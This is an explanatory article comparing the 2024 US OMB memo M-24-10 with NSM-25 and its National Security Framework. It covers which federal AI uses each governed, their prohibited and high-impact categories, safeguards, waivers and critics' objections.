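# US Government Rules on AI Use: The OMB Memos and the National Security Framework

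## What were the two sets of rules, and which systems did each cover?

US federal agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks ranging from checking benefit claims to analyzing foreign intelligence. In 2024 the government adopted two sets of rules for its own use of AI, neither of which covered use by private companies. The first, issued in March, governed AI in ordinary agency systems. The second, issued in October, governed AI in national security systems (NSS), the government information systems that federal law sets apart because they handle classified information or serve intelligence, cryptologic, command or weapons functions.

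The March rules were a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding management instructions to federal agencies. OMB's director, Shalanda Young, signed the memo, M-24-10, on March 28. The memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), is addressed to every agency under a broad statutory definition that includes executive departments, military departments, government corporations and independent regulators. The definition excludes a few bodies, including the Government Accountability Office and the government-owned, contractor-run laboratories that do defense research.

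OMB based these orders on two recent statutes on government AI and on its older authority over how agencies manage information. One public commenter doubted that this authority allowed OMB to make agencies stop using AI that broke the rules. In *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), its reply to public comments on the draft, OMB maintained that it did. But OMB would not commit in advance to punishing agencies through their budgets, so compliance depended on its ordinary oversight.

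Presidents use national security memoranda to give cabinet secretaries and the heads of security agencies orders on defense, intelligence and foreign policy. On October 24, 2024, President Biden issued NSM-25, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It bound all intelligence community agencies, and any other agency when it used AI as a component of an NSS. It exempted the Executive Office of the President, which houses the president's own staff. Most of the working rules were in a companion document issued the same day, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024).

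Nobody outside the government could sue under either set of rules. Young noted that M-24-10 creates no rights or obligations for the public, and both NSM-25 and the Framework carry the standard clause denying any right "enforceable at law or in equity." Other law still applied, so someone who lost a benefit because of a faulty AI system could still claim a denial of due process. OMB stressed that its safeguards supplement existing legal duties.

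### The common origin

Both sets of rules go back to Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Section 10 of the order dealt with the government's own use of AI and led to M-24-10. Section 4.8 told White House national security officials to prepare a memorandum for the president. The law firm Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) described NSM-25 as the fulfillment of that section. Under the order's text in the Federal Register (2023), the memorandum was to set risk practices for national security uses of AI that might affect the rights or safety of Americans and, "in appropriate contexts," of foreigners, and to direct further action against adversaries' use of AI.

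The order also set the boundary between the two. Section 10.1(i) excluded AI that agencies use as a component of an NSS from OMB's guidance and left that subject to the coming memorandum. Because the president had made this division, OMB could not undo it when it wrote M-24-10. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from NIST, the government's standards institute. The rules stayed in place until OMB replaced M-24-10 in April 2025 and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced NSM-25 in June 2026.

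### What counts as a national security system

The definition in the U.S. Code, at 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6), begins with any information system, telecommunications included, that an agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or other organization uses or operates on its behalf. Such a system is an NSS if it meets any one of these tests:

- Its function, operation or use involves intelligence activities.
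- Its function, operation or use involves cryptologic activities (making and breaking codes) related to national security.
- Its function, operation or use involves the command and control of military forces.
- Its function, operation or use involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon or weapons system.
- Its function, operation or use is critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions.
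- Procedures for classified information protect it at all times, where an executive order or an act of Congress authorizes that secrecy in the interest of national defense or foreign policy.

The statute makes an exception for routine administrative and business applications, such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management. This exception applies only to the test for systems critical to military or intelligence missions. An Army payroll system therefore does not become an NSS merely because the Army needs to pay its soldiers to keep fighting. But a payroll system that an agency permanently runs under classification procedures, perhaps because it holds the names of undercover officers, is an NSS because classification is enough by itself.

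The tests also vary in strictness. A system that only supports a military mission must be "critical" to it to qualify. A system qualifies under the intelligence test if its use "involves" intelligence activities, and the statute sets no minimum for how much of the system's work they must make up. Much of the public argument over M-24-10's scope was about how loose the intelligence test is.

### What M-24-10 left out, and what it kept

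M-24-10 excluded any AI "being used as a component of a National Security System." The exclusion depended on the system that contained the AI, not on which agency owned it. The memo would not have covered AI inside a classified network run by the Department of Agriculture, but it would have applied if the Defense Department used AI to screen job applicants on an ordinary personnel system.

M-24-10 referred agencies to other policies for the systems it excluded: the forthcoming memorandum, the Defense Department's strategy for responsible AI, the intelligence community's AI ethics principles, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Until October 2024, departmental policies governed AI in these systems, with no government-wide counterpart to OMB's memo.

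M-24-10 also had some agency-specific exemptions, in addition to the exclusion for NSS. The Defense Department did not have to list its AI uses individually or publish an AI strategy, but those were its only exemptions. Instead of the list, it had to report yearly totals showing how many of its uses affected people's rights or safety and how far those uses complied with the memo. Its ordinary systems were otherwise subject to the same rules as those of any large department. It had to name a Chief AI Officer, convene a board of senior officials to govern AI, and publish a compliance plan. By December 1, 2024, it also had to apply the memo's safeguards to "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI or stop using it.

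Intelligence agencies had far fewer obligations. They did not have to follow the safeguards even for their ordinary systems, though Young encouraged them to do so. They were also exempt from the inventory, the yearly totals, the strategy and the duty to share AI code. Their remaining duties were mostly organizational. The memo's closing table of deadlines does not exempt them from naming a Chief AI Officer or publishing a compliance plan. OMB attributed the difference to Congress. The Advancing American AI Act, one of the two statutes behind the memo, places no requirements on the intelligence community, and its inventory rule excludes the Defense Department.

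### The objection that the exclusion was too wide

OMB took comments on its draft from November 2 to December 5, 2023, and received 208 written submissions. Some commenters objected to the exclusion of national security systems (NSS), arguing that the definition of an NSS was too broad and that an agency could use it to exempt a system whose national security purpose was trivial. They worried most about law enforcement and immigration, where AI can lead to people losing their liberty and agencies often have a security mission they could cite to justify an exemption.

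Other commenters asked about "dual-use systems," meaning systems that do both security and ordinary work and that both civilian and intelligence agencies use. Some wanted M-24-10 to cover these systems explicitly, except when an intelligence agency was the user. A third group wanted to remove all special treatment of the Defense Department and the intelligence community.

OMB changed nothing on this point. It answered mainly that section 10.1(i) of the executive order barred it from including NSS. It also argued that agencies would not abuse the category, because federal law limits the grounds for calling a system an NSS and the designation is not one "for an agency to make lightly," since it brings strict cybersecurity controls. OMB cited two presidential directives as the source of those controls, National Security Directive 42 of 1990 and National Security Memorandum 8 of 2022.

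The legal answer seems right about who could have changed the boundary between the two sets of rules, but it doesn't address the complaint that the boundary was in the wrong place. The point about cybersecurity has some force, since an agency that relabeled a system as a national security system to escape M-24-10 would take on expensive security work. Under the U.S. Code's *National security systems* provision, the head of the agency operating the system is responsible for that work. Still, the expense would discourage only agencies whose systems don't already have the label. A border or police system that already involves intelligence work could add new AI tools without that extra expense. OMB also offered no rule for dual-use systems.

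Later events suggest that sorting the systems was harder than OMB's reply implied. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) rescinded both directives that OMB had cited and replaced them with new security requirements. It kept the statutory definition and added two groups of systems from a neighboring section of the law. It also ordered every agency to keep a yearly inventory of its NSS, and gave the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), the interagency body that sets policy for these systems, 60 days to form a working group to "deconflict" which systems at civilian agencies are NSS. The working group would have been unnecessary if the classification had been clear and consistent across the civilian agencies, where the commenters had expected trouble.

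### What NSM-25 ordered

Section 4.2 of NSM-25 called for the Framework as a national security counterpart to M-24-10. The Framework had to be public and, where feasible and lawful, consistent with OMB's policies. The White House set its minimum contents: a Chief AI Officer and a governance board at each covered agency, a set of prohibited uses, a set of "high-impact" uses with minimum safeguards, and arrangements for training, whistleblowers, inventories and waivers. A committee of deputies at the National Security Council had to approve the text and review it periodically.

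The heads of eight named departments and offices, and of any other agency using AI in an NSS, then had 180 days, until late April 2025, to issue or update guidance for their own components. The Director of National Intelligence's office did this on behalf of all 18 intelligence organizations. Each department had to show its guidance to the president's national security adviser before issuing it, revisit it every year, and publish it where feasible, with a classified annex if needed. In practice, a Treasury analyst would follow the Treasury's guidance, which had to align with the Framework.

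The rest of NSM-25 covered matters beyond the government's use of AI, namely recruiting foreign talent, building computing facilities, protecting American AI from foreign spies, voluntary safety testing of private companies' models, and international norms.

The Framework's scope clause covers AI used as a component of a national security system (NSS), the same use that M-24-10 excludes. The White House added that all AI use by federal agencies falls under either M-24-10 "and its successor policies" or the Framework. Because the statement included successor policies, OMB could rewrite its memo without changing the boundary between the two.

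The two documents left some government AI uncovered. Both exempted basic research, and applied research unless its purpose was to develop a particular AI application for the agency. Neither seems to have covered AI in the national security systems of the Executive Office of the President. M-24-10 applied to the office but excluded AI in those systems, and NSM-25 covered such systems but left the office out of its definition of covered agencies.

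### One face-matching tool in two systems

Suppose the Department of Homeland Security buys a program that compares a photograph of a face with stored photographs. It first installs the program in a system at border crossings, where officers use it to check that travelers match their passports. The system does no intelligence work and holds nothing classified, so it meets none of the tests for an NSS, and M-24-10 applies. The department has to assess whether this use is rights-impacting or safety-impacting. If M-24-10 presumes that it is, only the department's Chief AI Officer can decide otherwise. The officer has to base that decision on a written risk assessment and report it to OMB within 30 days.

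Now the department installs the same program in a classified counterterrorism system, where analysts compare faces in surveillance images with those of suspected terrorists. The system involves intelligence activities and is always under classification procedures. Either fact alone makes it an NSS, even if the program's code and error rate are unchanged. The Framework therefore applies, along with any guidance the Secretary of Homeland Security has issued under it. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), a copy of the full Framework in a public database of AI policies, again makes the Chief AI Officer the central official, in charge of compliance and of any waiver, a written decision to set aside a safeguard for a particular use. But the officer reports waivers to the Secretary and the national security adviser, and OMB has no role.

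Neither set of safeguards would apply to a third installation. The department's own intelligence office, which is part of the intelligence community, might use the program on an ordinary system to let staff through its front door. M-24-10 would cover that system, but the memo's safeguards do not bind intelligence agencies. The Framework's safeguards would not apply because the system is not an NSS.

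The hardest case is a single face-matching service that answers requests from both the border system and the counterterrorism system. Both documents apply to agencies' use of AI, and to the AI function rather than the whole information system around it, so the natural reading is that each request falls under the rules for the system that sent it. But an agency could argue that the service is itself part of an NSS, because its use "involves" intelligence activities, and that the Framework therefore governs every request, including the traveler's passport check. The commenters had asked OMB about such systems, but neither M-24-10 nor the Framework settles the question.

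## Which uses of AI did each set of rules ban or treat as high-risk?

The Framework lists nine prohibited uses of AI. M-24-10 banned no use outright, but it required agencies to apply a set of safeguards, called the minimum practices, to any AI that affected people's rights or safety, and to stop using any AI that did not meet them.

Under the memo, agencies were not supposed to use AI if its expected benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks or if testing did not show that it worked. If the risks exceeded an acceptable level and the agency could not reduce them enough, it had to stop using the AI as soon as practicable. It also had to stop using AI to make decisions if it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. These requirements were among the minimum practices, which an agency's Chief AI Officer could waive for a particular system. *Biden Sets AI Rules for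 National Security* (Liang, 2024) points out that the Framework allowed similar waivers of its own safeguards but not of its prohibited uses.

### The nine prohibitions

The White House began with a general rule that agencies must not use AI in ways that violate domestic or international law. It then prohibited them from using AI with the "intent or purpose" to do any of the following:

- Profile, target or track people based solely on their exercise of legally protected rights, such as free expression and assembly.
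- Unlawfully suppress or burden free speech or the right to a lawyer.
- Unlawfully disadvantage someone because of ethnicity, national origin, race, sex, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or religion.
- Infer a person's emotional state from data about them, except for a lawful and justified reason, such as supporting the health of government staff who consent.
- Infer a person's religion, ethnicity, race, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or politics from biometric data alone.
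- Estimate collateral damage and casualties before a strike without rigorous testing of the AI and oversight by trained staff.
- Make the final decision on a person's immigration classification, including asylum, or on their admission to the United States.
- Produce and distribute reports or intelligence analysis based solely on AI output, without a warning that lets readers recognize this.
- Remove the human "in the loop" from critical steps in informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

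The nuclear, immigration and biometric bans are the closest to absolute because they have no exceptions, but they are narrow. AI can recommend an asylum decision as long as it does not make the final one. The biometric ban covers only inferences from biometrics alone, so it does not apply to an agency that guesses someone's religion from a face scan and a surname. Under the nuclear ban, AI can help assess a warning of attack if a person stays involved in the critical steps. Biden and President Xi Jinping of China renewed their commitment to human involvement on November 16, 2024, according to a Bloomberg report that Liang cited.

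The rules on emotions, casualty estimates and AI-only reports are closer to conditional permissions. Military planners may use AI to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill, provided they test the system throughout its life and the trained staff responsible for the estimates exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care." The Framework sets no maximum error rate and does not specify how closely the staff must check each estimate. The exception for inferring emotions is looser still, because it allows any justified reason and lists staff health only as an example.

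### Objections to the wording

Patrick Toomey of the ACLU (American Civil Liberties Union) and Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, both objected to the word "solely" in the ban on tracking people for exercising their rights, because an agency can usually find a second reason for tracking someone. Their comments appeared in a collection of expert reactions that Just Security, an online journal of national security law, published the day after the Framework came out. An agency could, for example, use AI to follow protest organizers who had also traveled abroad. Even if the travel were irrelevant, the tracking would no longer be based solely on the protests.

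Toomey wrote that Homeland Security and FBI intelligence work had long shown how easily agencies get around such limits. He gave no specific cases, but Patel wrote that Homeland Security's internal watchdogs had repeatedly failed to stop the surveillance of Americans for their political beliefs. DFRLab's *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an annotated edition of NSM-25 with comments from ten experts, also lists narrow drafting of the prohibitions among the experts' concerns. But Toomey and Patel were two of the ten, so it adds little independent support.

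The ban on using AI to track people "solely" because of protected activity probably needed some qualifier. A foreign spy may also attend rallies, and a flat ban on considering the rallies could have stopped an agency from using AI to track the spy's contacts there. But "solely" is about the weakest qualifier available. "Mainly" would still have allowed tracking in the spy case, and it would have made it harder for an agency to avoid the ban by citing a flimsy second reason.

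Toomey complained more broadly that the qualifications weaken the prohibitions. That seems right about "unlawfully." A ban on unlawfully suppressing speech forbids only what the law already forbids, so it is mainly useful as a reminder to the people who buy and run AI. The phrase "intent or purpose" limits the whole list. If poor data caused a watchlisting tool to wrongly flag members of one religion, and nobody had intended that, the agency would not have broken the ban on discrimination. The Framework deals with accidental bias through the safeguards for high-impact AI, which a Chief AI Officer could waive.

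Officials defended the rules in general terms, arguing that agencies would adopt AI faster if they knew what they could and could not do. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), an unnamed senior official conceded that the prohibitions were "not surprising" but said that unclear policy and law had led to less experimentation. National security adviser Jake Sullivan made the same case publicly in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), saying that "uncertainty breeds caution" and comparing the rules to early railroad safety standards that let trains run faster. He also promised regular updates to the Framework.

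This argument is strongest for the prohibitions with the fewest qualifications. An immigration official can tell without legal advice that AI must not make the final decision on an asylum claim, but an intelligence officer who wants to infer a suspect's emotions has to work out what counts as a "lawful and justified reason." The Framework's only example concerns staff health, which doesn't help with a suspect.

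Other contributors to the Just Security collection were less critical. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former White House official, was encouraged that the list existed and that it included emotion detection, despite the caveats. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, worried that the prohibited and high-impact categories could unduly limit national security uses, since China would not observe American restrictions. He wanted the government to keep reviewing the categories.

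### M-24-10's two classes

M-24-10 has separate definitions for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety. AI is rights-impacting if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or organization, with a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on any of these:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- equal opportunities, such as fair access to housing, credit and jobs
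- access to critical government resources or services

AI is safety-impacting if its output could significantly affect the safety of human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets, including classified information. The output can have this effect by producing an action or by serving as a principal basis for a decision. The definition therefore covers machines that act without a human decision, such as self-driving vehicles, and it does not require an identifiable victim.

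Young added Appendix I, which lists 14 purposes for which AI is presumed to be safety-impacting and 14 for which it is presumed to be rights-impacting. Many of the safety purposes involve physical systems: power grids, dams, nuclear reactors, vehicles, workplace robots, hazardous chemicals and industrial waste. Others include protecting voting systems, detecting weapons, summoning first responders and enforcing sanctions.

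The list of rights-impacting purposes covers most of the ways a government makes decisions about people. Its longest entry, on law enforcement, includes face matching, license plate readers, gunshot detection, crime forecasting and parole decisions. Other entries cover immigration, education, housing, employment, loans, government benefits and child custody. The list also includes blocking protected speech, copying someone's voice without consent, and translating official communications when a person's answers are legally binding. Medical uses appear in identical words in both the rights and safety lists.

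The presumption applies whenever AI controls or "significantly influences" the outcome of a listed activity. The definition sets a higher bar, because it requires the AI to be a principal basis for a decision. Chief AI Officers could therefore decide that a listed use did not meet the definition. For instance, forecasting crime in a neighborhood is on the list of rights purposes, but a Chief AI Officer could argue that the forecast is not the basis for a decision about any specific person.

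When M-24-10 came out, the ACLU called the range of uses it presumed to be high-risk "appropriately broad". But the ACLU objected that the memo's exceptions and waivers for national security and law enforcement weakened the protections.

### The Framework's high-impact class

The Framework puts its high-risk uses into one main class, high-impact AI. (OMB's 2025 guidance also uses this term, as the ACLU noted, but defines it differently.) Under the Framework, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to privacy, safety, civil liberties, civil or human rights, democratic values, international norms or national security itself. An operation that harmed nobody in the United States could qualify because it might damage an international norm. Agencies had to check every existing or planned use against this definition,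 and the White House told them to presume that AI was high-impact if it controlled or significantly influenced any of seven activities:

- Tracking or identifying people in real time, from biometrics alone, for military or law enforcement action.
- Classifying someone as a known or suspected terrorist, insider threat or other security threat, to inform decisions that could affect their safety, liberty, job, immigration status or constitutional rights.
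- Determining a person's immigration classification or admission to the country.
- Carrying out activities in M-24-10's Appendix I, under certain conditions.
- Designing, developing, testing, managing or decommissioning sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials or devices that someone could unintentionally turn into weapons.
- Operating or deploying malicious software that lets AI, without human oversight, rewrite code in risky ways, spread by itself, or damage or disrupt critical infrastructure.
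- Using AI as the sole means of producing and distributing finished intelligence analysis.

The Appendix I activities count only if they occur within the United States, affect US persons (mainly citizens and permanent residents), or bear on immigration or entry to the country. If an analyst at an overseas base used AI to search recorded video of a foreign street for a foreigner's face, the search would meet none of these conditions. The presumption about real-time tracking would not apply either, because the video is a recording. The agency would still have to decide whether the search met the general definition of high-impact AI, but without presuming that it did. M-24-10 makes no such distinction by place or nationality.

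The National Security Framework has a separate class for AI that affects federal personnel, meaning service members, civilian employees and people to whom an agency has offered a job. AI falls into this class if it is "a significant basis", even if not a principal one, for a decision with a legal or similarly serious effect on the person. The framework presumes this class includes AI used to decide hiring, pay, promotion, demotion or dismissal, or to assess job performance or physical or mental health. It gives these people protections beyond those for high-impact AI. M-24-10 has no separate class for government staff and lists employment decisions among its rights-impacting purposes.

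Department heads had to add their own categories where their missions called for it. They had to publish these additions but could put some in a classified annex, so the public might not see a department's full list of prohibited uses.

### The two lists compared

The table shows how each document treats seven kinds of use. A use not listed in M-24-10's appendix could still meet one of the memo's general definitions.

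| Use of AI | M-24-10 | The Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring emotions | Presumed rights-impacting | Prohibited, except for a lawful and justified reason |
| Biometrics | Presumed rights-impacting for identification in policing, one-to-many searches in public places, and border access | Prohibited for inferring traits such as religion or race from biometrics alone; presumed high-impact for real-time identification from biometrics alone for military or police action |
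| Immigration decisions | Presumed rights-impacting | Prohibited if AI makes the final decision; presumed high-impact if it significantly influences the decision |
| AI-written intelligence reports | Not listed | Prohibited without a sufficient warning; presumed high-impact if AI is the sole means of producing finished analysis |
| Nuclear weapons | Not listed, though controlling the safety of reactors, nuclear materials and waste is presumed safety-impacting | Prohibited to remove the human from critical steps in a president's decision; presumed high-impact for work on sensitive materials or devices at risk of unintended weaponization |
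| Biological and chemical materials | Presumed safety-impacting for transport, safety, design and development of hazardous agents, and for delivering them | Presumed high-impact for work on sensitive materials at risk of unintended weaponization |
| Self-spreading code | Not listed, though cyber intrusions during a police investigation are presumed rights-impacting | Presumed high-impact for malicious software that spreads without human oversight |

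On paper, the Framework was stricter than M-24-10 about emotion detection and immigration. M-24-10 allowed an agency to let AI make the final decision on an asylum claim if the agency followed the minimum practices, including those on human oversight and appeals. The Framework banned this regardless of safeguards, but only in national security systems. An asylum office's ordinary case-management system came under M-24-10, so the ban did not cover the system where someone might be most likely to automate the decision.

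Small changes could move an activity from prohibited to high-impact. For example, the Framework prohibits an agency from circulating, without a warning, an intelligence assessment written solely by AI. With a clear warning on the first page, the same assessment is permitted, subject to the safeguards for high-impact AI. The Framework does not specify how much human work it takes for an assessment to no longer count as solely AI-written, so an analyst who rewrote one paragraph could argue that neither provision applied.

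Immigration decisions raise a similar problem. The ban applies if AI issues the final decision, but if an officer approves the AI's recommendation, the use is classified only as high-impact. The ban sets no minimum time for reviewing a file, so an officer who approved hundreds of recommendations a day without reading them might still comply. Preventing this would then depend on the safeguards for high-impact AI, which require agencies to guard against excessive reliance on AI.

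The entry on malicious software may be the most permissive on the Framework's list. An agency could deploy AI-driven code that spread by itself and disrupted critical infrastructure, as long as the agency applied the safeguards and complied with other laws.

### Autonomous weapons

The Framework's only sentence on AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons places them under Defense Department Directive 3000.09 and its successors. The version in force in 2024, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a 2012 directive. A defense official called the update "a clarification, not a major change," according to DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology program.

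The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a missile that homes in on a chosen aircraft, engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive bans neither kind, but it requires designers of both to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." This does not mean that a person has to approve each shot.

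Developers must test these weapons under realistic conditions, including against enemies who adapt. Each weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from the operator. Operators need training and clear controls for switching functions on and off. Lawyers must review each weapon before the military acquires it.

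Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials at two points. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development begins. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again before the military fields it, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment can require both reviews again.

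Weapons exempt from the senior reviews include semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews for urgent military need. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, so the Framework's entry on malicious software covers systems that the directive does not.

In its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), Human Rights Watch criticized the Pentagon for keeping the 2012 phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" without clarifying it. Senior reviewers must apply this standard case by case. Their approval makes named officials responsible for each decision, but the directive sets no fixed minimum of human control that outsiders could use to judge those decisions.

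On the White House press call, a reporter asked whether the administration would consider banning lethal autonomous weapons and noted that AI was already helping to select targets in the Middle East. The officials did not commit to a ban, but pointed to Directive 3000.09 and to a political declaration on military AI that about 60 countries had joined.

The directive binds only the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* criticized this limit, noting that the CIA has played an active part in armed drone operations abroad. The Framework may have narrowed this gap. One official on the press call described it as requiring "adherence" to the directive. On that reading, the CIA would have to follow the Pentagon's weapons policy, since the Framework covers the agency's national security systems. But the Framework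 itself states only that the directive's policies "cover" AI in such weapons. The senior reviews are also a Pentagon procedure, and the Framework does not assign anyone to carry them out for a CIA weapon.

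## What did an agency have to do before using high-risk AI, and who could check?

Both M-24-10 and the Framework required agencies to assess, test and monitor high-risk AI, and most of the steps were the same. They differed more in who could find out about the AI or challenge it. M-24-10 required agencies to notify the public and hear their appeals. Under the Framework, this applied only to federal personnel, and most reports went to officials inside the government.

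### The steps before and during use

Suppose again that the Department of Homeland Security runs a face-matching program in an ordinary border system and in a classified counterterrorism system. M-24-10 presumes the border use is rights-impacting. The Framework presumes the counterterrorism use is high-impact if matches significantly influence whether analysts classify someone as a suspected terrorist. Only M-24-10 has a procedure for rebutting its presumption.

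The department then writes an impact assessment for each use. The assessment must state the program's purpose, expected benefits and risks, including the ways it could fail. It must also show that the program suits the task better than alternatives, such as having officers compare photographs by eye. Young also told agencies to record which groups the AI would affect most and to pay special attention to underserved communities.

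As part of the assessment, the department checks where the program's data came from, how good it is and whether it fits the task. A program trained mostly on passport photographs might do badly on blurred surveillance images. If the department can't get the data, it has to get a description of it from the vendor. M-24-10 already required a data review, and in firmer terms, since the Framework requires much of its review only "to the extent practicable." Faiza Patel, in the Just Security collection, nevertheless welcomed the Framework's review as an addition to OMB's rules.

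Next, the program should pass tests under realistic conditions before the department uses it. If a vendor won't share its code, the department can, under M-24-10, send the program test queries and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results back.

Someone who did not help develop the program then evaluates it. M-24-10 requires this evaluation and says it must be part of an approval process, such as the authorization a federal system needs before it operates. The Framework requires the evaluation only where practicable. Under both documents, the evaluator must be independent of the developers but not of the agency, and can be the agency's own Chief AI Officer.

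Both documents require the department to check whether the program performs worse for some demographic groups. For rights-impacting AI, M-24-10 also requires it to check whether the AI could use other traits as stand-ins for race or another protected characteristic.

The department also has to train the program's operators and guard against automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily. Under M-24-10, it must identify any decisions the AI may not make without extra human oversight, and provide a fail-safe where nobody could step in quickly enough. The Framework calls for "appropriate" human consideration or oversight, clear human accountability and a way to refer risky uses to senior leaders. Those leaders must also approve uses that could harm the country's reputation or foreign policy interests.

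Once the program is running, M-24-10 requires a human review at least once a year and after any significant change. The review has to include new tests and involve an official who neither developed nor operates the program. The Framework requires reviews "at appropriate intervals," which leaves the timing to the agency. But it also requires a protected channel for operators to report unsafe or prohibited uses, which M-24-10's minimum practices don't include.

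### Notice, appeal and opting out

Suppose the border program wrongly finds that a traveler doesn't match her passport, and an officer turns her away. Under M-24-10, the department has to tell her that AI led to the decision, how to contact the agency and whether she has a right to appeal. If she contests the result, a person has to consider her case promptly, where practicable. She could also have asked at the start for a person to check her identity instead of the face scan.

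M-24-10 requires agencies to take these steps and consult affected communities only for rights-impacting AI. For both rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, agencies have to publish a plain-language description and notify people who use a service that relies on it. Other laws take precedence over all of these requirements, and some have exceptions. During a criminal investigation, for instance, an agency can delay notice until shortly before trial. It doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it uses the AI solely to deal with fraud, cybersecurity incidents or crime. A Chief AI Officer can also waive the opt-out requirement if the human alternative would be less fair or if offering it would cause the agency undue hardship.

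If the counterterrorism program wrongly matched the same traveler with a suspected terrorist, the Framework would give her no notice, appeal or opt-out. Only federal personnel get comparable protections. For example, an analyst who lost access to classified information partly because of an AI system would be entitled to notice, subject to other law, and to human review of an appeal where practicable. Agencies must also, "as appropriate," consult their workforce about such systems and get individuals' consent.

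The Framework did not distinguish between terrorism suspects and asylum seekers on notice. Agencies have good reason not to notify a terrorism suspect, who might flee or destroy evidence. They have less reason not to notify an asylum seeker, who already knows that the government is deciding her case. The Framework could have required notice in cases like hers, with an exception for secret evidence.

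### Waivers

Agencies could waive any of these minimum practices. For example, during a hostage crisis, the department's Chief AI Officer might waive realistic testing of the face-matching program because testing would delay a rescue. Both documents require the officer to base a waiver on a risk assessment of the particular system and its context.

| | M-24-10 | The Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Chief AI Officer, who cannot delegate the decision | The Chief AI Officer, who cannot delegate the decision |
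| Grounds | Following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical agency operations | Following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical agency operations, or cause exceptionally grave damage to national security |
| Duration | No fixed limit, but the agency must certify every year that the waiver is still valid | Up to one year, renewable |
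| Who receives a report | OMB, within 30 days | Agency leadership immediately, and the department head and national security adviser within three days |
| What the agency publishes | A summary of each waiver and its justification, where law and policy allow | The total number of waivers and how many are active |

The Framework's grounds for waivers are similar to those in M-24-10, which already allowed waivers to protect critical operations. The Framework added only one ground, exceptionally grave damage to national security. Its one-year limit on waivers is also a modest difference, because it sets no maximum number of renewals. But a waiver under the Framework lapses unless someone renews it, which makes it harder for an agency to forget about one.

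Under M-24-10, an agency that could not meet the December 1, 2024 deadline for a particular use could ask OMB for a single extension of up to a year. OMB decided whether to grant the extension, whereas an agency could in effect give itself extra time with a waiver.

### What agencies had to disclose

M-24-10 required most agencies to list every AI use each year, send the list to OMB and publish a version of it. From 2024 they also had to mark the rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses and explain how they were managing the risks. *The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (DHS, 2025) is the department's public list of its unclassified and non-sensitive uses, with full details in a spreadsheet. A traveler could look there for the border program.

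The counterterrorism program would go into the Framework's inventory instead. That inventory covers only high-impact uses, and agencies send it to the national security adviser but don't have to publish it. For each use, they describe the purpose, benefits and risks, and how they manage those risks. The public gets the yearly waiver count, the unclassified lists of categories that departments have added, and whatever parts of their oversight officials' yearly report agencies can release.

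These disclosures would not tell an outsider which programs the Framework covered. Patel pointed out that civil society groups could hardly assess the safeguards without knowing which set applied to a given program. The ACLU had already sued for this kind of information before NSM-25 came out. FedScoop's *ACLU seeks AI records from NSA, Defense Department in new lawsuit* reported that the suit sought records from the Pentagon and the National Security Agency, which collects foreign communications.

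### The officials in charge

Both documents made the Chief AI Officer responsible for promoting AI within the agency, which included removing barriers to its use and arguing for its benefits. The same officer also had to manage AI's risks by enforcing the safeguards and deciding when to waive them. An officer under pressure to deliver a new system would have a reason to grant waivers generously.

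At large agencies, M-24-10 required the deputy secretary to chair the AI governance board, which met at least twice a year, with the Chief AI Officer as vice chair. The White House let the Chief AI Officer chair the Framework's boards or choose the chair. One person could therefore evaluate a system, waive its safeguards and run the board that received the evaluation. Agencies could use their existing M-24-10 boards for this work, which may have reduced the problem in some departments.

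Privacy and civil liberties officers were the main internal check. The Framework required agencies to have such officers and to have them report directly to the agency's head or principal deputy. Their suggested tasks included investigating misuse, handling complaints and passing serious findings to the national security adviser. But they could not block a system or veto a waiver, and the Framework let the Chief AI Officer consult "other relevant agency officials" about a waiver instead of them.

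### Did the security agencies police themselves?

On the day NSM-25 came out, the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, complained that it relied too heavily on agencies to police themselves (Miller, 2024, *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups*). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, similarly objected in the Just Security collection that the intelligence agencies would be "grading [their] own homework" on waivers, and noted that there was no mandatory external oversight board.

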